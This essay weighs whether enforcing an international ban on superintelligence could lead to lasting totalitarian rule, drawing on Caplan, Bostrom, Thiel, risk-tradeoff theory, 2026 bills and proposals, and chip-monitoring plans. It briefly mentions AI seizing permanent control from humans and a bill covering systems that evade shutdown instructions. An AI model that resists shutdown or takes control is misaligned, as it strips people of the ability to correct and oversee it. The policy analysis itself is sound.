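# Totalitarian lock-in versus AI catastrophe: weighing the two risks of an AI ban

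## The two outcomes and the choice between them

An AI ban is an enforced international prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental work. People who want a ban fear that such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. A ban could prevent this, but enforcing it would require an authority that can find out who is building the forbidden systems anywhere in the world and is strong enough to stop them. Such an authority might turn into a permanent tyranny, or might leave a later tyrant the tools he needs.

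The worry predates the current debate about AI. In a 2008 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that turning to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could lead to totalitarianism. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the world may need strong international institutions to stop the misuse of dangerous technologies, but that totalitarian actors could capture those institutions. The organisation says it is unsure how to weigh that need against that danger.

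### Defining the outcomes

An AI catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. This definition leaves out many other harms AI could do, such as cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It also leaves out a dictator who rules the world with the help of obedient AI, which counts as totalitarian lock-in instead because a human is still in charge.

Totalitarianism seeks control over all of public and private life and tolerates no independent institutions. Authoritarianism is less extreme. It mainly suppresses political rivals, and may leave a business, a church or a family alone as long as nobody in it challenges the ruler. Most people do not want to live under totalitarian rule, so totalitarian regimes, as 80,000 Hours describes them, rely on mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology. They can do enormous harm quickly. The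 Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in the four years it ruled the country.

An enforcement agency that spied on researchers or jailed its critics would do real damage, and it might push a country toward authoritarian rule. That would still fall far short of totalitarian lock-in, the outcome that critics of a ban fear most. Lock-in means totalitarian rule over all or nearly all of the world that nobody can end, from within or without, for a very long time. 80,000 Hours uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a slightly wider category, which includes a regime that dominates only a substantial part of the world. On its account, a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate, and entrench itself indefinitely. Many such regimes have emerged, but none has entrenched itself indefinitely.

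An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by extinction or by a condition from which humanity cannot recover. The idea goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A tyranny meets that definition only if it lasts. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that ruled for a decade as an "endurable" risk. He thought it would be extremely horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover.

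In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) examines how to define the term precisely. She finds a definition limited to extinction too narrow, because some futures in which people survive look about as bad. One example is an oppressive totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live in very poor conditions. She therefore counts any event that is roughly as bad as early extinction, or worse. Totalitarian lock-in and AI catastrophe can both meet this standard, but neither does so automatically. Greaves points out that the replacement of humans by other beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that they had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. A permanent loss of control to AI would be an existential catastrophe on most accounts of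 what is valuable, but that depends on what the AI did afterwards.

Extinction is certainly permanent, but nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover could know whether the regime would last. If an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value of the future, people might have to wait centuries to learn whether they had suffered one. Greaves tentatively favors a definition based on expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a new regime has a 60% chance of lasting for good, and that it would destroy nearly everything of value if it lasted but do no permanent damage if it didn't. The takeover then immediately reduces the future's expected value from *V* to about 0.4*V*. Under this definition, the catastrophe has already happened, even if the regime later collapses.

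The comparison also depends on values, so two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about which outcome to fear more. How bad extinction is depends on disputed questions in population ethics. Someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live will regard early extinction as an immense loss. Someone who thinks an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people may disagree, as may someone who gives far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Greaves notes that people who reject the usual view of how bad extinction is are still likely to count a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

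### Risk–risk tradeoffs

Regulators of medicine, cars and chemicals have faced smaller versions of this problem for decades. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave regulators common terms for it in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). A risk–risk tradeoff is a choice in which reducing one risk raises another. The target risk is the one a policy aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one the policy creates or raises. Aspirin, for example, eases a headache but can upset the stomach or even cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness. For an AI ban, the target risk is AI catastrophe and the countervailing risk is totalitarian lock-in.

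*What's the Risk in Risk?*, Daniel Esty's 1996 review of the book, describes its four types of tradeoff. In a risk offset, the side effect cancels part of the reduction in the original risk. Risk substitution replaces the old risk with a new one. A risk transfer moves the same kind of risk to a different population, and a risk transformation creates a different kind of risk for a different population. A ban that led to tyranny would be a substitution if the people it saved from AI also had to live under the tyranny. It would be closer to a transformation if the worst of the tyranny fell on their descendants, who had no say in the decision.

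Wiener's later article *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) explains the tradeoff with a curve that he and Graham borrowed from economics ("iatrogenic" is the medical word for harm caused by treatment). One axis measures protection against the target risk and the other protection against the countervailing risk. The curve marks the best combinations a society can reach with its present methods. Wiener's example is the airbag. According to the US government figures he cites, by 1997 driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Making airbags less powerful would save some children but lose some adults, which is a move along the curve. A "smart" airbag that saved more of both would shift the whole curve outward, an improvement Wiener calls "risk-superior".

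For AI, strict worldwide enforcement sits near one end of the curve and no enforcement near the other. The risk-superior option would be a verification method that reliably exposed forbidden AI projects but was of little use for watching citizens. Much of the argument about a ban is over whether such a method exists.

Wiener did not intend the framework as a case against regulation. He thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, and he warned that some claims about side effects were exaggerated. He also cautioned that although critics of asbestos removal pointed to injuries among removal workers, those workers would have faced some danger in any other job, so only the extra danger counts against the policy. Likewise, a ban is responsible only for the totalitarian risk it adds to what the world would face anyway.

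The framework also helps to explain why a countervailing risk can go unnoticed. An agency with a narrow mandate tends to ignore harms that fall outside it, especially when the people who bear them have no voice in its decisions. An agency with the sole task of stopping superintelligence would have this weakness. The usual remedy is to have a higher body weigh all the risks together. Graham and Wiener rejected a single national or international "physician king" with the power to settle such tradeoffs, and preferred to teach officials at every level to weigh risks more broadly. Esty thought them too timid and favoured a small central group of experts. Their dispute was about good administration, but an AI ban adds a further problem, because a central body strong enough to balance the two risks might itself lead to totalitarian lock-in.

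The comparison with ordinary regulation has limits. Wiener could count the people airbags had saved and the people they had killed, and engineers could redesign the bags after the first deaths. Neither an AI catastrophe nor totalitarian lock-in has ever happened, so there is no similar data, and a mistake in either direction might leave nobody able to correct it.

### Why the question arose in 2025 and 2026

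In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast in which humanity does not survive unchecked AI progress. Its 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls on the United States and China to pause frontier AI research together for a couple of years, Semafor reported. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 23 September members of Congress presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Maura Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The same day, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), by the campaigner Andrea Miotti, urged governments to act without "waiting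 for another warning shot".

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a co-sponsor of the bill, urged her party to take up the pause and the ban. On 30 November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proposals for slowing or limiting AI development. Two days later Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" (Mint, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor*, 2026).

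### Bans and managed slowdowns

These proposals are either AI bans or managed slowdowns. An AI ban forbids developing superintelligence, for a fixed term or indefinitely. A managed slowdown is an agreement that caps the pace of AI development and lets the cap rise, without prohibiting superintelligence.

In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Al Landes (2026) distinguishes three measures in the bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that reports often conflate: a temporary pause on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a new federal department to regulate the industry, and a permanent prohibition on superintelligence that only another act of Congress could undo. The threshold measures compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which developers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or numbers of specialised chips. Individuals who broke the law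 could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, the definition includes any system capable of planning to undermine human dominance. The prohibition also covers systems that show warning signs, such as evading shutdown instructions. This breadth gives enforcers more to monitor. As a national law, it would not be an AI ban in the international sense, though it directs the US government to seek agreements with other countries. Both versions of the bill were in committee at the time of Landes's report.

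In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown. His proposals include independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. He calls a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. Casar answered that the law must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

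OpenAI's plan is also closer to a slowdown. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Anews reports that these limits could change as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's leaders add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, so their slowdown could in principle become a refusal to go further.

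A permanent ban needs enforcement for as long as anyone could break it, and each new government inherits the enforcement system. A slowdown may need less enforcement, particularly if it binds a handful of companies in one country. Amodei's version relies on export controls to hold China back, which involves policing shipments of chips and access to data centres. A worldwide cap might need as much enforcement as a ban, because its inspectors must be able to detect cheating and might have to look in the same places. A slowdown also gives less protection than a ban, because it still permits people to build superintelligence, and the added safety depends on how well they use the time. A fixed-term ban like Plan A's is in between. It requires strong enforcement and sets a date on which governments could dismantle the enforcement system, though they might not do so.

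### What the comparison needs

Weighing a ban against its alternatives takes five quantities.

- The monitoring required. Watching large data centres is a different undertaking from watching everyone who owns a computer, and the answer may change as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls.
- The chance of abuse. This is the probability that the enforcers, or whoever takes over from them, use the machinery for repression, and that the repression grows into totalitarianism. Bostrom's phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" describes the danger: a surveillance system built for limited use that a later ruler could switch to total control.
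- The duration of the resulting rule. A tyranny of 20 years and one of 20,000 years call for very different weights, and only something like the second is a lock-in.
- The totalitarian risk without a ban. If the chance of lock-in were 3% without a ban and 4% with one, the ban would be responsible for one percentage point. The figure could even be negative. 80,000 Hours observes that most plausible routes to stable totalitarianism, and possibly all of them, make use of advanced AI, so a ban might close some of those routes.
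- The probability of AI catastrophe, both with and without a ban. A ban that developers evade, or that collapses after ten years, removes only part of the risk, and that part is all that its supporters can set against the dangers of enforcing it.

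## The argument that guarding against catastrophe invites tyranny

Caplan set out his warning about world government at length in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the essay collection that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published in 2008. In a 2019 paper Bostrom suggested, by contrast, that some inventions might be so dangerous that civilisation could survive them only with intense surveillance and strong global governance. The technology investor Peter Thiel has since cited that paper as evidence for a fear much like Caplan's, and has applied that fear to AI.

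### Caplan's argument

Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, by Caplan's count, and they could have kept power with a small fraction of that violence. He says they used the rest because they wanted to change human behaviour radically. They carried out their threats on a massive scale to make them credible.

Caplan did not set out his case against global unification as a formal argument, but its steps are roughly these:

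1. Totalitarian rule becomes more likely when large movements believe that the world faces a grave danger and that only great sacrifices can avert it.
2. Problems that seem too big for any one country push governments to pool their powers, which makes a world government more likely.
3. A world government could turn totalitarian, even if it began as a democracy.
4. Free countries weaken totalitarian regimes by showing that people can live better. A totalitarian world government would have no free rival, so it could last much longer than past regimes did.
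5. Uniting the world against a catastrophe therefore raises the risk of lasting totalitarian rule.
6. People often exaggerate the dangers they want to unite against, so unification may be a greater threat than the danger itself.

Caplan's evidence about movements comes from what totalitarians believed. Communists believed that private ownership of the means of production was an evil they had to abolish by any means necessary, and the Nazis believed that the "Aryan race" faced decay and extinction. He thought that extreme pessimism about the environment could likewise become the excuse for a "Green totalitarianism". These cases suggest that totalitarian movements usually believe in some grave danger. But they provide little evidence of how often a movement with such a belief turns totalitarian, because Caplan did not count the movements that never did, such as the campaigns for nuclear disarmament.

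He thought world government was unlikely in the near future, since countries had lately been more inclined to split than to merge, but likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. The European Union had already brought its members "perhaps half-way to regional government" without military conquest, and other regions might copy it. World government might also grow out of environmental policy. Governments that despaired of solving environmental problems one treaty at a time might sign a single treaty covering all of them, put economic pressure on countries that refused to join, and set up a global environmental agency. Because environmental rules affect so much of the economy, an agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

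The weak point in Caplan's argument is the claim that governments would find separate treaties hopeless. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without forming a political union. But that treaty covered a narrow class of products, and Caplan's argument fits better for activities that run through the whole economy.

The journalist Robert Wright argued that people should welcome some loss of sovereignty. He asked whether they would rather fear death in a biological attack or let international inspectors search their freezers for anthrax in the unlikely event that evidence pointed to them. Caplan called this "best-case thinking" because it assumes that the people who control the inspectors will remain as restrained as they were at the start.

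The most original part of Caplan's argument is that a world government would have no rivals. He argues that Soviet and Chinese rule softened when new leaders lost faith in a system that plainly made people poorer and less happy than their neighbours. A regime can shut out the rest of the world to prevent this, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind and may become easy to conquer. A world government would not face this choice, because it could stagnate for centuries with no competitor to overtake it, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. Caplan's estimate of the risk rises steeply if the number of independent countries falls to one.

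Caplan thought that better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but probably would not make it last longer, because totalitarian governments had been stable without it as long as their leaders stayed committed. After Stalin, for example, the Soviet authorities kept the nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

Caplan conceded that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, "a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil". But he distrusted people who said this was the case, because he thought history showed that moderation and inaction were underrated. Many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century gradually grew rich, while countries that waged "total war" on it often choked off growth, and some starved their people.

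The comparison with poverty gives us reason to ask for good evidence before accepting a claim of doom, but it doesn't carry over easily to extinction. Poor countries could wait, watch what worked elsewhere and change course, whereas people who wrongly ignored a warning of extinction would have no later chance to act. The historical record is also bound to make such warnings look false, since nobody would be left to record one that came true.

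A tyranny might also fail to prevent the catastrophe that justified it. Caplan observed that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, because warning of a disaster looks like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Yet totalitarian methods work well for goals that brute force can achieve, and Stalin's government built nuclear weapons very quickly. A totalitarian regime enforcing an AI ban might therefore close laboratories effectively but ignore an engineer who thought its own AI systems were unsafe.

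### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either invariably or by default. People can't put a ball back after drawing it.

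Bostrom illustrates the idea with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might ban physics research, but the secret would still get out. They would then have to confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informants and perhaps execute people caught with forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order breaks down altogether.

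Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is that of today's world, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states. People and governments also have varied motives, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it.

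Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. That is a much lower bar than existential catastrophe. Risking permanent tyranny to avoid a disaster from which humanity could recover would make little sense unless the disaster was much more likely. An AI catastrophe, in the sense used here, is more comparable to totalitarian lock-in. Bostrom also sketches a stricter version of his hypothesis, limited to existential catastrophes.

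Bostrom argues that a general defence against black balls would require preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict. To show what such policing might look like, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the recording and may call the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind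 readers how people could use such a system.

Bostrom argues that the Panopticon might soon be affordable. He calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, governments could monitor the entire world population for less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is a supposition about future prices, and he does not derive it from the cost of any existing system. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. That was less than 1% of world GDP in 2019 after adjusting for differences in price levels between countries, but slightly more than 1% at market exchange rates. The exact percentage makes little difference to his argument. He adds that the system could even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

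Bostrom's paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance, though readers often take the Panopticon as a recommendation. He says that the hypothesis gives a reason for both measures, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance because he thinks people already know them well, and he warns readers not to infer that he considers these drawbacks minor.

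The drawbacks he does mention overlap with Caplan's. Surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently harmful ideology captured it, the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative, so nobody could show there was a better way to live.

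### Turnkey totalitarianism and the case for building early

Bostrom thinks there may be too little time to build the surveillance system once a black ball has appeared. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments would then have hours or days to act, while a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build. International agreements are also slow. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

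Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby. He admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He quotes a 2013 comment by Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who imagined a government that installed compulsory cameras in every home and used them only with a warrant. The government might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool in the hands of people who panicked, meant harm or trusted their own judgement too much. Bostrom suggests that technical and institutional safeguards could reduce the danger, but he does not claim to know how well they would work.

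He answers Sanchez's worry by arguing that even a dangerous project might lower the total risk of totalitarianism. If well-meaning people build a surveillance system carefully in calm times, they may pre-empt a worse system that less careful people would have built in a crisis.

This reply requires that building an early, careful system lower the overall risk of totalitarian rule. Let *q* be the probability that, without an early system, a crisis leads governments to build a crude one. Let *c* be the probability that the crude system ends in totalitarian rule, and *e* the probability that the early one does. If the early system always prevents the crude one from being built, it reduces the overall risk when *e* < *qc*. For example, if *e* is 2% and *c* is 10%, the early system is safer only if *q* is above 20%.

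The assumption that one system replaces the other is doubtful. In a crisis, frightened governments might keep the careful system and remove its safeguards, which would be quicker than building a new one. Bostrom notes that a well-designed system might inspire other countries to build systems without the same democratic protections. In either case, the early project would fail to prevent the dangerous one and might even help create it.

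He also replies, without relying on pre-emption, that the protection might be worth it even if the project raised the risk of totalitarianism on balance. This is close to Caplan's concession about the lesser evil. The two differ mainly over how readily they would believe the world is in such danger.

### A democratic world government

According to a footnote in Caplan's chapter, Bostrom suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system of separate states does. If the world is going to unite at some point, it might be safer for democracies to unite it first.

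Caplan replied that this would not help, because he expected any world government to begin democratically. He saw at least a modest probability that it would later become totalitarian, and no free country would then remain outside it as a safety valve.

Bostrom had also described a way to reach world government without democracy. A country that made a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence might use it to subjugate everyone else. Caplan found this highly implausible because he thought modern communications would spread the discovery before the first country could use it to rearrange world politics.

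If Caplan was right that breakthroughs spread quickly, keeping many independent countries is good protection, and moves towards unification are the main thing to avoid. But if whoever leads in AI could stay ahead long enough to conquer their rivals, a world of separate states could become a world dictatorship without anyone having agreed to unite. Caplan's footnote states only what he expected of communications in general. It doesn't analyze AI, where a developer might be able to keep its most capable system secret and use it to extend its lead.

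### Objections to Bostrom

Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, known as the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysics student in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual in a similar way.

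If so, surveillance could start a vicious circle. Governments that feared would-be destroyers would watch people more closely, the growing repression would radicalise more people, and the governments would then have grounds for still more surveillance. Ćirković concludes that preventing totalitarianism also reduces catastrophic risk, and he wants governments to limit the influence of totalitarian ideologies and help people leave them. On this view, the two risks rise together over at least part of the range, so a policy that lowers one may lower both.

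He gives no estimate of how many dangerous people totalitarianism creates, and his central example comes from a novel. He also considers a second route in that novel, in which deep ecological ideology radicalises an American billionaire. Without data, we can't tell whether surveillance would drive more people to violence than it would stop. The circle matters most for technologies that a few angry people could use by themselves.

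Ćirković's other objection is to Bostrom's urn metaphor. Bostrom treats invention as largely random, so that people learn what a ball is only after drawing it. Ćirković thinks researchers could find the dangerous branches in advance by mapping possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can repair a fault without monitoring every part of the car because she knows which parts are likely to fail. He presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's proposals, and he defends Bostrom against the charge of promoting totalitarianism. He accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary if the world were unlucky enough.

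A government able to prevent a catastrophe may still choose not to, just as many governments subsidise fossil fuels although they know that burning them does harm. A world government would first have to stay in power, so it would have reason to crush opponents and hold back any invention that might strengthen them, dangerous or not. It would also have reasons to keep dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's Panopticon relies on AI to watch everybody, and he suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter states from cheating. The enforcers of an AI ban could likewise be tempted to exempt their own systems.

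Other technologies might offer protection without surveillance. For example, cheap vaccines and good protective equipment could reduce the harm from an engineered pandemic. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close when defences become affordable, so the disagreement is about whether they would be ready in time. A new defence protects no one until it is distributed, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

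### Thiel's version

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He presents his fear in religious terms, as a choice between Armageddon and the Antichrist, meaning a person or system that seeks to rule a single world state. He explained it at length in *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024. He thinks two old novels about the Antichrist, by Vladimir Soloviev and Robert Hugh Benson, have a plot hole, because neither explains how the villain comes to rule the world. In his view, the invention of nuclear weapons made an explanation possible. The Antichrist would talk about Armageddon all the time, and people would accept a world state out of fear.

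Thiel repeated the point to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. D'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* quotes him as saying that people who talk about existential risks should also talk about the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state", because one-world governance is the "default political solution" to all the other risks. Lonsdale's sympathetic commentary, *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes more of the passage, in which Thiel connects constant talk of existential risk with demands for regulation. In remarks quoted by the magazine Arc, he adds that people who want "peace at any price" will not think hard about the details, and so are likely to get an unjust peace.

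This is close to Caplan's argument about fear and unification, and Thiel shares his concern that a world state would have no outside check. Thiel compares such a state to an East Germany that no one could escape. In the Hoover interview he also applies the argument to AI, saying that a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop people from programming dangerous AI, and that only something powerful enough to control the whole world could do that.

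Thiel attributes more to Bostrom's paper than it contains. He describes a solution in which a world government with extremely effective police also forces people to hold less diverse views. Bostrom discusses changing people's motives, but he thinks it would be difficult and would offer "only very partial protection". Thiel also leaves out that Bostrom declines to judge whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall.

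Thiel says people should worry about both dangers, but much more about the world state, because nobody else is worried about it. Neglect can be a good reason to study a risk, but it doesn't make the risk more likely or show that a particular policy would increase it. In his retelling of the biblical story, the world state comes first and then the AI "still goes mad". If a ban were likely to lead to both disasters, it would be worse than useless, but Thiel gives no reason to expect this beyond the order of events in scripture.

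He also objects that a society without growth becomes nasty, because people can gain only at one another's expense, and that it will drift towards totalitarian rule. According to *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on his thought, the case against regulating AI must also assume that AI is the only likely source of technological growth in the near future. Even if that is true, a ban on superintelligence could leave less capable AI on the market. The objection is much stronger against a ban that also covered ordinary AI tools.

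### From general surveillance to an AI ban

Bostrom's case for watching everybody depends on a technology that individuals can use with materials they can find almost anywhere. He distinguishes this from a race to build superintelligence, where the danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful organisations. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take more risk. Bostrom finds it less clear that domestic surveillance would help in this case. It might even make conflict between states worse, since governments with great control over their citizens have been able to fight bloodier wars.

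He also calls restricting access to materials and equipment a "great way" to reduce some threats. This approach fails when too many parts of the economy need the materials, or when they are already widely available. If superintelligence requires large stocks of specialised chips, inspectors could monitor the chips without monitoring private homes. Thiel's remark about keystrokes would be right only if someone could build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, or steal one and run it on them. A register of chips would also be far less useful to a later dictator than a system that made everyone wear a camera.

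Caplan's main concern was the loss of independent countries, not surveillance, so narrower surveillance does not answer him. An AI ban needs the kind of international authority that might lead to that loss. For this concern, the form of the ban matters more than the amount of monitoring. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would keep its own government, and people in one could still see how people lived in the other. Caplan's argument about the missing rival would not apply to such a treaty, but it would apply if a single superpower imposed the ban on everyone else by force. Bostrom acknowledges that this would satisfy his hypothesis too, since a dominant state could stabilise the world without legitimate authority.

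A treaty agency might still acquire more power over time, as Caplan predicted for environmental policy. A rule against the largest AI training projects would affect few companies, but a broader rule, such as the Sanders and Casar bill's prohibition on systems that show warning signs, could apply to any business that develops AI. The more of the economy an agency has to supervise, the more it resembles Caplan's global regulator. He also thought it extremely difficult to stop the development of any technology that people want to buy. This suggests that commercial demand would put constant pressure on an AI ban and lead its enforcers to ask for more power.

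Caplan's premise about fearful movements applies only partly to a ban. Campaigners for a ban do believe in a grave danger, and some would accept large sacrifices to avoid it. But Caplan traced totalitarian terror to the goal of remaking human nature, which required rulers to coerce almost everyone. Most people could obey a ban on superintelligence without changing anything they do, so its enforcers would have much less reason for mass violence, although a ruler with other aims could still use the emergency as an excuse.

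Bostrom's argument for acting early also applies to AI. If governments calmly negotiated an agreement before an AI disaster, they might spare the world much harsher controls after one. The agreement would have to work well enough to prevent the disaster, or at least to persuade frightened governments that they needed nothing stronger. It also would not stop general surveillance, which Bostrom expects to grow anyway because it helps companies target advertisements, police catch criminals and authoritarian governments suppress their opponents.

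## How much monitoring an AI ban would need

Building a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so most plans for an AI ban start with the chips. Monitoring could extend from the chip factories to the companies that buy the chips, and to the data centres and training runs that use them. Controls on published research, individual researchers, and the phones and laptops that billions of people own would be even more intrusive.

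Two detailed proposals show how far enforcers might have to go. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

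The other proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, or Plan A, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Plan A is a managed slowdown that includes a pause in the mid-2030s. The United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* and defends its monitoring rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

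### Chip factories and chip sales

Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines those plants depend on. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors would still have few sites to check.

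Under the draft treaty, inspectors would track every AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's governing council could cap total production so that no country built up a stockpile before withdrawing. The main hardware companies employ about a million people, most of whom would have little contact with the inspectors, who would monitor production lines and shipping records.

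Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve each transfer. It would normally approve sales between member countries but not sales to outsiders. Members would also need authorisation to sell outsiders even non-AI chips if the manufacturing process was 28 nanometres or finer, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. People in a country that refused to join might therefore find it harder to buy a computer, even if nobody there was working on AI.

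Plan A has similar rules for this layer. Chip factories, and customers such as Google, would register with the government and accept inspections, and a customer would need permission to resell chips. Alexander compares this to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register, inspectors check their security, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. The rules irritate doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but a month of Xanax still costs about $14, and he does not think they have made the country an Orwellian dystopia. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries to about the 95th. This is a rough estimate, since he first guessed a move from the 40th to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted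 said from the 20th to the 95th.

The comparison works well for record-keeping. If anything, the medicine rules are more personal, since they record what individual patients take, while a chip register mostly records companies. The comparison works less well for leaks. Officials can tolerate some Xanax reaching the black market, but Scher and colleagues want a treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence even once. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that serves as the standard unit in these proposals. One smuggled chip is harmless, because a frontier model takes thousands. But the register has to be stricter if a dangerous project needs fewer chips, and the number needed is falling.

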